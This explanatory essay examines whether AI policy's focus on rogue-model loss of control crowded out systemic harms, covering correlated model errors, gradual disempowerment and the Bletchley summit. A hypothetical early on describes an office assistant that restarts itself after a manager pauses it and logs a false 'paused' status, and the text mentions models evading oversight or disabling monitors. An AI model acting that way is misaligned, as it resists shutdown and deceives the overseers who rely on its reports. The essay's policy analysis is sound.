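# Loss of Control and Systemic Risk in AI Policy: Did a Focus on Rogue Models Narrow the Agenda?

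## What do "loss of control" and "systemic risk" mean in this dispute?

Loss of control and systemic risk are two terms for large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have held international summits on advanced AI, passed laws about it, and set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test the most capable models and study their risks. Both terms appear throughout the resulting documents, but their meanings vary between documents.

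One danger that governments named is that a powerful AI system could escape human control. Critics say that officials made this their main picture of AI risk, which is called rogue-model framing, and that it crowded out diffuse harms, which arise from many ordinary uses and decisions without any single model or person intending them. The crowding-out claim is true only if these other harms lost attention, money or legal coverage because rogue models gained it. Defenders reply that the fear of losing control of AI persuaded ministers to join talks on AI, and that the institutions they set up there later took up the wider harms too.

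The complaint dates back to at least the first AI summit, in November 2023. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for that summit, records the view of some experts that a focus on such risk "distracts from present harms". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) advised regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from risks with firmer evidence. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so the worry about diverted resources is not limited to critics of the focus on loss of control.

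Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK paper defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the models that qualify change as AI advances. A narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify, however good it is.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might get a chatbot to write a thousand convincing phishing emails. In one sense the chatbot has not malfunctioned, since it did what the fraudster asked.

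Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or could do so only by making extreme sacrifices. Official wordings differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, describes systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice, which guides companies on complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a passage that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes alongside the report's. A company that could not shut down a model for one afternoon would have lost control under the code's wording, but probably not under the report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition that people could act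 on and found none in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Suppose an office assistant program has to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday, and a manager pauses it on Thursday. The program uses its access to the scheduling settings to restart itself, and leaves a log entry that gives its status as paused. It could do this without malice or a mind, and the report uses words such as "scheming" to describe outward behaviour, without implying sentience.

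Passive loss of control, or accumulated delegation, does not require such behaviour. It happens when people hand over decisions until taking them back is impractical. For example, a town council might let software rank applicants for public housing. At first a clerk checks every ranking. Because the software is usually right, the clerk starts checking one in ten, then only those that draw complaints, and the council does not replace two colleagues who retire. Five years later, a councillor finds that the rankings have been putting some families at a disadvantage. The council could still switch the software off, but it depends on it because nobody left on the staff can rank applicants by hand.

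The report gives several reasons why this happens. The system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to oversee meaningfully. People may simply trust the system, and research on automation bias has documented many cases of people relying complacently on automated recommendations. Competition adds pressure to delegate, because a company or government that delegates less than its rivals may fall behind.

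The UK paper had already described both routes in 2023. It noted that one can make the other easier, because a system that seeks influence can gain more of it where people have given up much of their control.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, unintended active loss of control has received the largest share of attention in the field, while the passive kind has had "particularly limited study". The report's own chapter is mostly about the active kind. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 experimental studies and excluded passive and delegated routes from their scope. Officials also tend to describe the active kind. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".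 Evasion is a feature of active loss of control, not of passive cases such as the housing software.

This supports about half of the critics' case. The literature is lopsided, but that does not establish that work on one kind of loss of control caused the neglect of the other. Active loss of control may just be easier to test. A researcher can put a model in a closed environment and see within a week whether it disables a monitor, whereas staff at a housing office take years to forget how to rank applicants.

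Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, would broaden the term much further. They observe that most writers use it for a takeover by a capable, misaligned system, one whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend. They define control instead as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, through AI that falls far short of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and such situations have long been possible. The advantage of this definition is that passive cases no longer seem marginal. But it also covers many ordinary institutional failures, and a regulator told to prevent loss of control in this sense would hardly know where to begin.

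### Accident, misuse and structure

An older division of AI risks into accidents and misuse explains why passive loss of control is so awkward for policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to analysts' reliance on these two categories. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to a single person who could have prevented it, either an engineer by being more careful or a user by being less malicious.

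They proposed a structural perspective as a complement, based on the observation that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still debate, this helped to push states that mostly thought they were defending themselves into a general war. The trains ran as designed, and there is no obvious culprit, because each general staff was reacting to the others' timetables and a more cautious officer in one capital would have changed little.

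Structural harm comes from incentives, market power or institutions that AI changes, rather than from a single accident or misuse. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi et al., 2019) gives a hypothetical example. An AI platform forecasts that maize yields will fall by 20% within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Prices jump, growers hoard their stocks, and poor households far away can no longer afford to eat. The harm occurs even if the forecast is right and everyone who reads it acts within the law.

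What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

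The Uber crash also exposes a weakness in the scheme, because the people who switched off the brake and their employer were identifiable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He said that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents still blame Boeing. A company might well prefer the structural account for that reason. The best answer is probably to ask about structure as well as who was responsible. The Uber crash was an accident, someone was responsible for it, and the incentives that produced it would have influenced the next team too.

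Loss of control can fall into any of the three categories. The active kind is an accident when nobody intended the behaviour and misuse when someone instructs a system to resist interference, a case that the *International AI Safety Report* also considers. The passive kind is mostly structural. A government that responds to concern about loss of control by testing models for deception is therefore looking for accidents, and could test every model on the market without noticing passive loss of control like that in the housing office.

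### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system fails. EU law defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the wider economy and the internal market. Trouble usually spreads from one institution to the next. One bank cannot pay a second, which then cannot pay a third, while depositors who hear the news withdraw their money from a fourth that was sound. Under the same provision, all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. Supervisors can judge little from size alone, so they also have to look at how the parts of the system connect.

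The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines "systemic risk" differently. Article 3(65), printed in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on things such as public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread along the chain of businesses that build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is almost word for word the UK paper's definition of frontier AI.

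In practice, the first filter is computing power. The Act's *Article 51*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can designate other models too. Lawmakers did not change the definition of systemic risk when they amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows changes to the list of definitions only on safety components and company sizes.

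Legal scholars disagree about whether this definition is narrow or broad. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) call it too narrow because the Act focuses on the abilities of one part of a system, whereas decades of research on finance examined interactions between parts. They point out that quite modest models can cause manipulation or discrimination at scale. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) finds the category potentially boundless, since almost any harm might count as an effect on "society as a whole". They disagree because they focus on different parts of the definition, which is strict about where a risk comes from and loose about what it may damage. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, is just as broad about damage. Its examples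 include self-replicating models, discrimination, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

The third meaning is looser and amounts to structural harm. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean broad negative effects for which no individual can be held accountable. The *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter of that name on matters such as jobs, market concentration and the environment, and defines the term as societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The report notes that the AI Act uses the term differently. The Act ties systemic risk to what the most capable models can do.

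Two officials could vote for the same resolution calling for a law on "systemic AI risk" and expect different laws. The first has the AI Act in mind. She worries that a frontier model could copy itself onto outside servers, and she wants tests at the handful of companies that train such models. The second used to supervise banks. He worries that forty lenders have each bought a cheap credit-scoring model, far from the frontier, from vendors who trained them on much the same data, so all forty may refuse the same creditworthy borrowers in the same week. This is correlated error, the same mistake made at the same time by many users because they rely on the same or similar models. Her definition excludes his case because the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. He would not call her case systemic yet, because only one component has failed and the wider effect depends on what it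 is connected to.

### Why "existential versus present harms" is a poor map

How a harm comes about is a separate matter from how bad or sudden it is. Journalists and researchers often conflate the two when they describe the dispute as one between people who fear human extinction and people who care about harms happening now.

Passive loss of control is the clearest example of a risk that doesn't fit the division between "existential" and "present" harms, because it can begin today, with systems already on sale, and slowly lead to catastrophe. The UK paper describes an economy that grows so dependent on AI that restoring human control becomes costly and risky, while AI systems steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. It compares stopping this process to stopping climate change, which many people recognise as a problem but still fail to halt. Kulveit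 and others, whose argument Chin and colleagues summarise, think that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences in this way. Some researchers use the term "accumulative existential risk" for many smaller harms building up into a catastrophe. The evidence is thin, and the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that writers have sketched the paths from active or passive loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

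The active kind does not fit either, since it need not be catastrophic. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale by Stix and others that begins with "deviation", where the damage is small and easy to interrupt. The invoice program that restarts itself would belong there. The *International AI Safety Report* offers the analogy of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. So a person who fears extinction may still side with the critics of rogue-model framing, because they think disaster is more likely to come through markets and governments. And someone who cares only about this year's harms has reason to want a test for whether an AI agent will stop when its user tells it to.

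## How can AI cause large harm when no model goes rogue?

AI can cause large harm while every model does roughly what its owner wants. People can delegate so many decisions that they lose the means of taking them back. Many organisations can make the same mistake at about the same time because their models are alike. AI can also weaken people whose work or consent others used to need, even if no one makes a mistake. The evidence is strongest for correlated errors, because anyone can measure them with two models and a set of questions. There is evidence for the early steps of accumulated delegation, but mostly scenarios for the later ones.

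### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

Suppose two insurers each employ forty people to assess claims. One buys an AI system that settles most claims within minutes, then uses some of the savings to lower its premiums. The other loses customers until it buys a similar system. At first both keep their assessors to check the results, but checking is expensive and rarely finds errors, so both check less each year. Older assessors retire, the insurers stop training new ones, and nobody updates the manual for assessing flood claims by hand.

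Then the first insurer discovers that its system has been underpaying a certain kind of claim for years. In the first year, it could have moved its forty assessors back to their old jobs. Now it has to find forty new ones, and its rival has no assessors left to hire away.

Each insurer had assumed that it could hire assessors again if the software failed. This was reasonable as long as the other insurer kept training them. Both relied on the industry's shared supply of trained assessors, so neither could have seen from its own accounts that the supply was disappearing.

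A cautious regulator would struggle to decide when to step in. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Under the precautionary principle, very roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. A regulator who applies it to one deployment of AI will allow the deployment, because the added risk is tiny and the benefit is obvious, but the principle may well support caution when applied to all deployments together. It doesn't settle which of the two to consider. The threshold for danger is also vague, so no single additional system ever seems to cross it.

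Research on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites, supports the step in which people stop checking, and few people dispute that competition creates pressure to cut costs. But going from a claims department to a society that can't govern itself without AI is a much larger claim, and the literature supports it with scenarios and historical analogies.

### From slow damage to collapse

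The best-known of those scenarios comes from Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most writing on AI and existential risk assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, that the catastrophe would be abrupt and large-scale. Her main example is an old thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills people so that they can't switch it off.

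Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The decisive route has one source and quickly affects every part of society, whereas on the accumulative route many AI systems each damage one part, and that damage makes the next part more fragile.

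Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices at will. Society survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People no longer trust what they hear, which hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario includes misuse, since somebody launches the cyberattack, but the hypothesis aims to explain why the attack is fatal when a healthier society might have survived it.

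Vredenburgh models this kind of risk on financial crises. No single bank is powerful enough to wreck the world economy on purpose. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The system therefore kept absorbing shocks until reserves had fallen too far, and the earlier near-failures gave nobody a reason to tighten the rules.

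One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected than ours, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread around the world, but not that the world can't recover from them.

Kasirzadeh also considers an objection that is harder to answer, that nobody could track so many interacting harms and so the hypothesis is useless for assessing risk. She replies that the world really is this complicated, and that regulators can at least learn from her account what to monitor, such as signs that several weakened systems are approaching a threshold together. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build the simulations and find the warning signals. Until they do, the hypothesis is difficult to test,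 because almost any series of harmful events could count as evidence for it.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence gradually, without any collapse. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental improvements in AI could undermine people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. In their account, these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need the taxes that workers pay. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would not have lasted long.

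Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI takes over more of the work, more of that revenue comes from a few companies that run the AI systems. Ministers then have a financial reason to put those companies ahead of ordinary citizens, whose main remaining leverage is their votes. AI systems also draft the laws and produce most of what citizens read about them. Each change makes the next one easier. The government might respond less and less to what its people want, even as the country becomes richer and more efficient.

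Tom Davidson makes the most serious objection, in a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI does all the work, wages disappear, but people still own the companies and machines, and capable AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax it. Most people might still lose out badly, but the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to act. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. He guesses that an outcome where everyone is disempowered even though AI is technically aligned is about ten times less likely than either of those.

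Jan Kulveit replied under the post that formal power often stops being real power. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from customs collectors of about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money. The taxes still carry the king's name, but he now has little say in them. Kulveit argued that the head of a large state or company likewise often serves it more than they control it. An AI system loyal to the state as an institution could leave the officials in charge with nothing to do but approve its decisions. If it were loyal to the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which the rest of the state would resist.

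Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history therefore fits an open struggle for power at least as well as a slow drift.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and thinks that this is not enough to protect everyone else. The disagreement is also partly factual. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion thread about the paper, one of its authors said the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The author imagined small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace that humans could not, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their states to fight, and nobody knows which they would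 do.

Even if Davidson is right, policymakers still face a very large harm, because the likely result is extreme concentration of power. He also suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, since a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. That advice works only if responding remains practical. In the insurance example, the company learned more about its problem every year, but the problem also became more expensive to fix.

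Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account and Kasirzadeh's for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, strikes and new laws. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to provoke resistance too, perhaps on a larger scale, because many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

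This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which nobody resists, though Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But resistance tends to need a visible grievance, and the banks in Vredenburgh's example were losing their resilience for years before anyone had much to protest about. Jedlička also acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

### A better algorithm can produce worse decisions

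Correlated error is easier to study because it has a precise mathematical form. The usual comparison is with a field planted with a single variety of wheat, which can yield well for years and then fall to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that shared algorithms can do harm even when no such shock occurs.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm chooses whether to use its own recruiter or an algorithm from a vendor that serves both firms. Recruiters and the algorithm all rank the candidates with some random error, but the algorithm is more accurate. The two recruiters make their errors independently, whereas two firms that use the algorithm receive the same ranking. A randomly chosen firm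 hires first and takes the top candidate on its list. The other firm then takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate recruiters are, there is some higher level of accuracy at which an algorithm leaves both firms worse off than if both had used recruiters, even though each firm does better by using it whatever its rival does. The proof needs two mild conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each list is still better on average than the second. The second is that the firm hiring later does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because that rival is more likely to leave the best candidate behind.

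The argument itself is short:

1. Choose an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or with its own recruiter.
2. At that level, a firm gets the same result when both use the algorithm as it would get by using a recruiter against a rival with the algorithm.
3. A firm with a recruiter does better still if its rival also uses a recruiter, because of the second condition.
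4. So both firms are worse off when both use the algorithm than when both use recruiters. Now make the algorithm very slightly more accurate. Each firm strictly prefers it, and the loss remains.

Intuitively, a second opinion is useful. Under these conditions, a committee filling two posts does better to hire one person, meet again the next day, and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the top two names from one meeting.

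The theorem does not imply that shared algorithms always do harm, since a nearly perfect one would lead both firms to the best candidates. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied how large the loss can become (this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg cited earlier). In a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice, they found that the total value of the people hired never falls below half of what the firms could achieve by coordinating their choice of advice. They call this reassuring, although losing half the value would be a disaster in most industries.

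The guarantee also assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate this assumption without limit, the loss is unbounded. A model that consistently marks down good applicants from one part of town would violate it for those applicants.

### Ten lenders and one model

The effect on individuals can be much larger than the effect on averages. Suppose a million people, all of whom would repay a loan, apply to each of ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders err independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, so everyone can almost certainly borrow from somebody. If all ten lenders use the same model, they reject the same 100,000 people, who then can't borrow from any of them.

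Both cases produce one million wrongful rejections. When errors are independent, the rejections fall on about 650,000 people, most of whom are refused once or twice and then get a loan from another lender. With a shared model, they all fall on the same 100,000 people. An inspector who tests the lenders one at a time finds a 10% error rate at every lender in either market. The inspector could tell the two markets apart only by comparing the lists of rejected people across lenders.

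Financial losses behave in a similar way. Let each of *n* firms have a loss with variance s², a measure of how widely it swings around its average. Let every pair of losses have correlation *r*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. The variance of the total loss is ns² from the firms taken singly, plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

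s²/n + (1 − 1/n)rs²

With 100 firms and no correlation, this variance is 0.01s². With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.505s², about fifty times as much, even though each firm looks as risky as before. Adding firms barely reduces it, because the first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows but the second approaches rs². A thousand firms with the same correlation still have a variance of about 0.5s². Financial supervisors have long worried about this kind of common exposure.

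### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Ten lenders might avoid the problem by buying ten different models, if the models differ enough. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether decision-makers who share data or models tend to fail the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) then tested models from many companies on a large scale.

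They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on the smaller leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the larger one it was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

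Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and about 7 points more often on the larger one. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. If that continues, improving each model separately will leave fewer errors, but the remaining errors will be more widely shared.

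The newest models in that study date from 2024, but a more recent test suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

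Using one model to check another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Some of this agreement has innocent causes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested gave the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them agreed on a wrong answer to each of six others, partly because of flaws in the test. People and models are also both more likely to give some wrong answers than others. Comparing models with random guessing therefore makes their agreement look more unusual than it is, and a comparison with human errors would be more useful. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison with people on creative tasks, in which answers from different language models resembled each other much more than answers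 from different people did.

The same team used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a pool of 20, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may not all be error. If every firm used the same model, 75% would receive no interview, because all the firms would interview the same quarter.

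A second simulation, in which each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take only one job, gave more mixed results. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better on average, because the favoured few had many offers to choose from. Firms did worst when they all shared one model and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

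Shared errors in hiring move jobs from some people to others, because the firms still fill their vacancies. Shared errors in lending may do more harm, because a bank that wrongly turns down a good borrower does not have to lend the money to somebody else.

The evidence is strong that different language models share many errors, but weaker that these shared errors already do large-scale damage. The studies relied on exam questions and simulated markets, and a 60% agreement rate can't be put into the variance formula as a correlation of 0.6. To find out what happens in practice, researchers would have to compare the decisions that many real lenders or employers make about the same people. Kim and colleagues note that such comparisons are rare, even though New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms.

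### Power and bargaining positions

AI can also do structural harm when it makes no errors. People can bargain with an employer or a government partly because it would lose something if they refused to cooperate. Suppose a strike by screenwriters would cost a film studio $10 million a month. If AI could produce passable scripts in the meantime, the cost might fall to $4 million. The writers would then have to accept worse terms, even if the studio never filmed an AI script and a regulator who tested the model found nothing wrong with it.

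Something like this happened in public in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America, the union of US screenwriters, went on strike. Among other things, its members demanded rules on how studios could use AI, and the contract that ended the strike included some. Jedlička cites the strike as an example of organised resistance, and it shows that workers can defend their position. But the studios still needed the writers. A strike is a much weaker threat when a machine can do the work equally well, so this success is weak evidence of how later disputes will end. The case also doesn't show how much bargaining power the writers had already lost to AI.

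The same reasoning applies to whole populations. Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power, but he expects the end of wages to concentrate wealth among those who own capital. He also accepts that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work has no economic value. Kulveit adds in reply that property rights and taxes depend on state enforcement. Today, people who lose their savings can usually go back to work. If they lived entirely on dividends or public payments, they would not have that fallback in a dispute with the government that protects or pays them. This argument is plausible, but nobody can yet test it against data from such an economy.

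In an older case, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used AI to target political messages. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues observe that in the scandal that followed, regulators and the public concentrated on the firm's use of illegally shared personal data, and paid much less attention to how AI lets campaigns target propaganda at particular voters. A campaign that obtained its data lawfully could still target voters this way. The case is good evidence that investigators can punish an offence and leave the underlying practice in place. But it is much weaker evidence of how much power such targeting gives campaigns, because it does not establish how many votes, if any, the messages changed.

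## What did the Bletchley summit put on its agenda, and what did it leave out?

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. The organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control and left most diffuse harms to other bodies, so critics of the focus on rogue models often start their history with this summit. The summit's papers only partly support them. Before the summit, the British government had published a warning about the cumulative effect of delegating decisions to AI, but almost none of that warning remained in the declaration.

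### How the organisers chose the topics

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, explained the summit's focus on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control, which it described only as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". It listed misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider risks that other processes could address better.

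Their reason was that others were already working on these harms. They pointed to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, as well as the UK's own plans for regulation. They wrote that they did not mean "to minimise" the wider risks, only to avoid duplicating that work. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British security think tank RUSI later defended the summit on the same grounds.

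This argument was reasonable, and there was also a case for hurrying. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, made that case to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times as much investment behind them. Even their makers could not predict what those models would be able to do. Sunak made a similar case in public. *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023) reported his warning that AI could, in the worst case, escape human control. But he also said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks yet, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

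However, this division of labour left some countries without a seat in the forums that handled the other subjects. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley that had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. Bringing them in was one of the summit's achievements, but the organisers had left biased software, for example, to forums such as the OECD, where none of the nine was a member.

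The UK government's discussion paper for the summit also excluded general models below the frontier, and it included narrow AI only if it had dangerous capabilities, for example in bioengineering. The former bank supervisor's example of forty lenders using similar credit-scoring models would have been out of scope for two reasons: the models were too ordinary, and the harm was neither misuse nor a system escaping control.

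### What the four risk tables concluded

On the first day, participants held four roundtables on risks and four on who should act. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of these discussions. The summaries are not British policy and do not record votes, so it is hard to tell how many participants agreed with any one sentence.

Participants in the roundtable on misuse concluded that models of GPT-4's generation made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Those in a second roundtable discussed unexpected leaps in ability and worried, among other things, that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly.

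The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, reached calmer conclusions than the summit's reputation suggests. Participants found current systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at long-term planning and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve in all three respects. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human oversight, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. Governments might therefore need to restrict some frontier development, or "potentially even" pause it, which would work only if they could stop bad actors from getting around the rules.

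Teo's summary also raises a quite different concern, which applies to a housing office as much as to a frontier laboratory. It mentions "decisions that should not be handed to an AI system" and the need to work out how society can avoid overreliance.

Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, chaired the roundtable on AI's integration into society. It reached the most alarmed conclusion of the four, that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The loss-of-control roundtable had said that current models posed no existential risk. By "existential", the first group was referring to the survival of institutions and the second to the survival of humanity, but the contrast doesn't fit the view that the summit was preoccupied with rogue AI.

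Participants at Schaake's table mostly wanted governments to use tools they already had. They suggested clarifying how existing privacy and liability rules apply to AI, and using public procurement to set an example. They also asked for continuous evaluations that cover whole workflows as well as fixed sets of test data. Such evaluations might have caught the problem in the housing office, where the danger lay in how staff came to use the rankings.

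### What governments agreed to do

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognised that AI was already used in housing, employment, education and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. It listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues to address, and called all of them "critically important". The Declaration therefore did not ignore everyday harms.

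But the signatories set a specific agenda only for frontier risk. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of it and to develop national policies that included testing tools, greater transparency from companies and more public-sector expertise. On the other harms, they welcomed existing efforts and promised to cooperate through existing forums. The Declaration wasn't binding. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was a communiqué and not a treaty.

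The more concrete results came on the second day. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), governments backed a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before release. Nine developers joined this plan, which focused on extreme risks and which they could in theory leave at any time. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, whose remit covered social harms as well as extreme risks.

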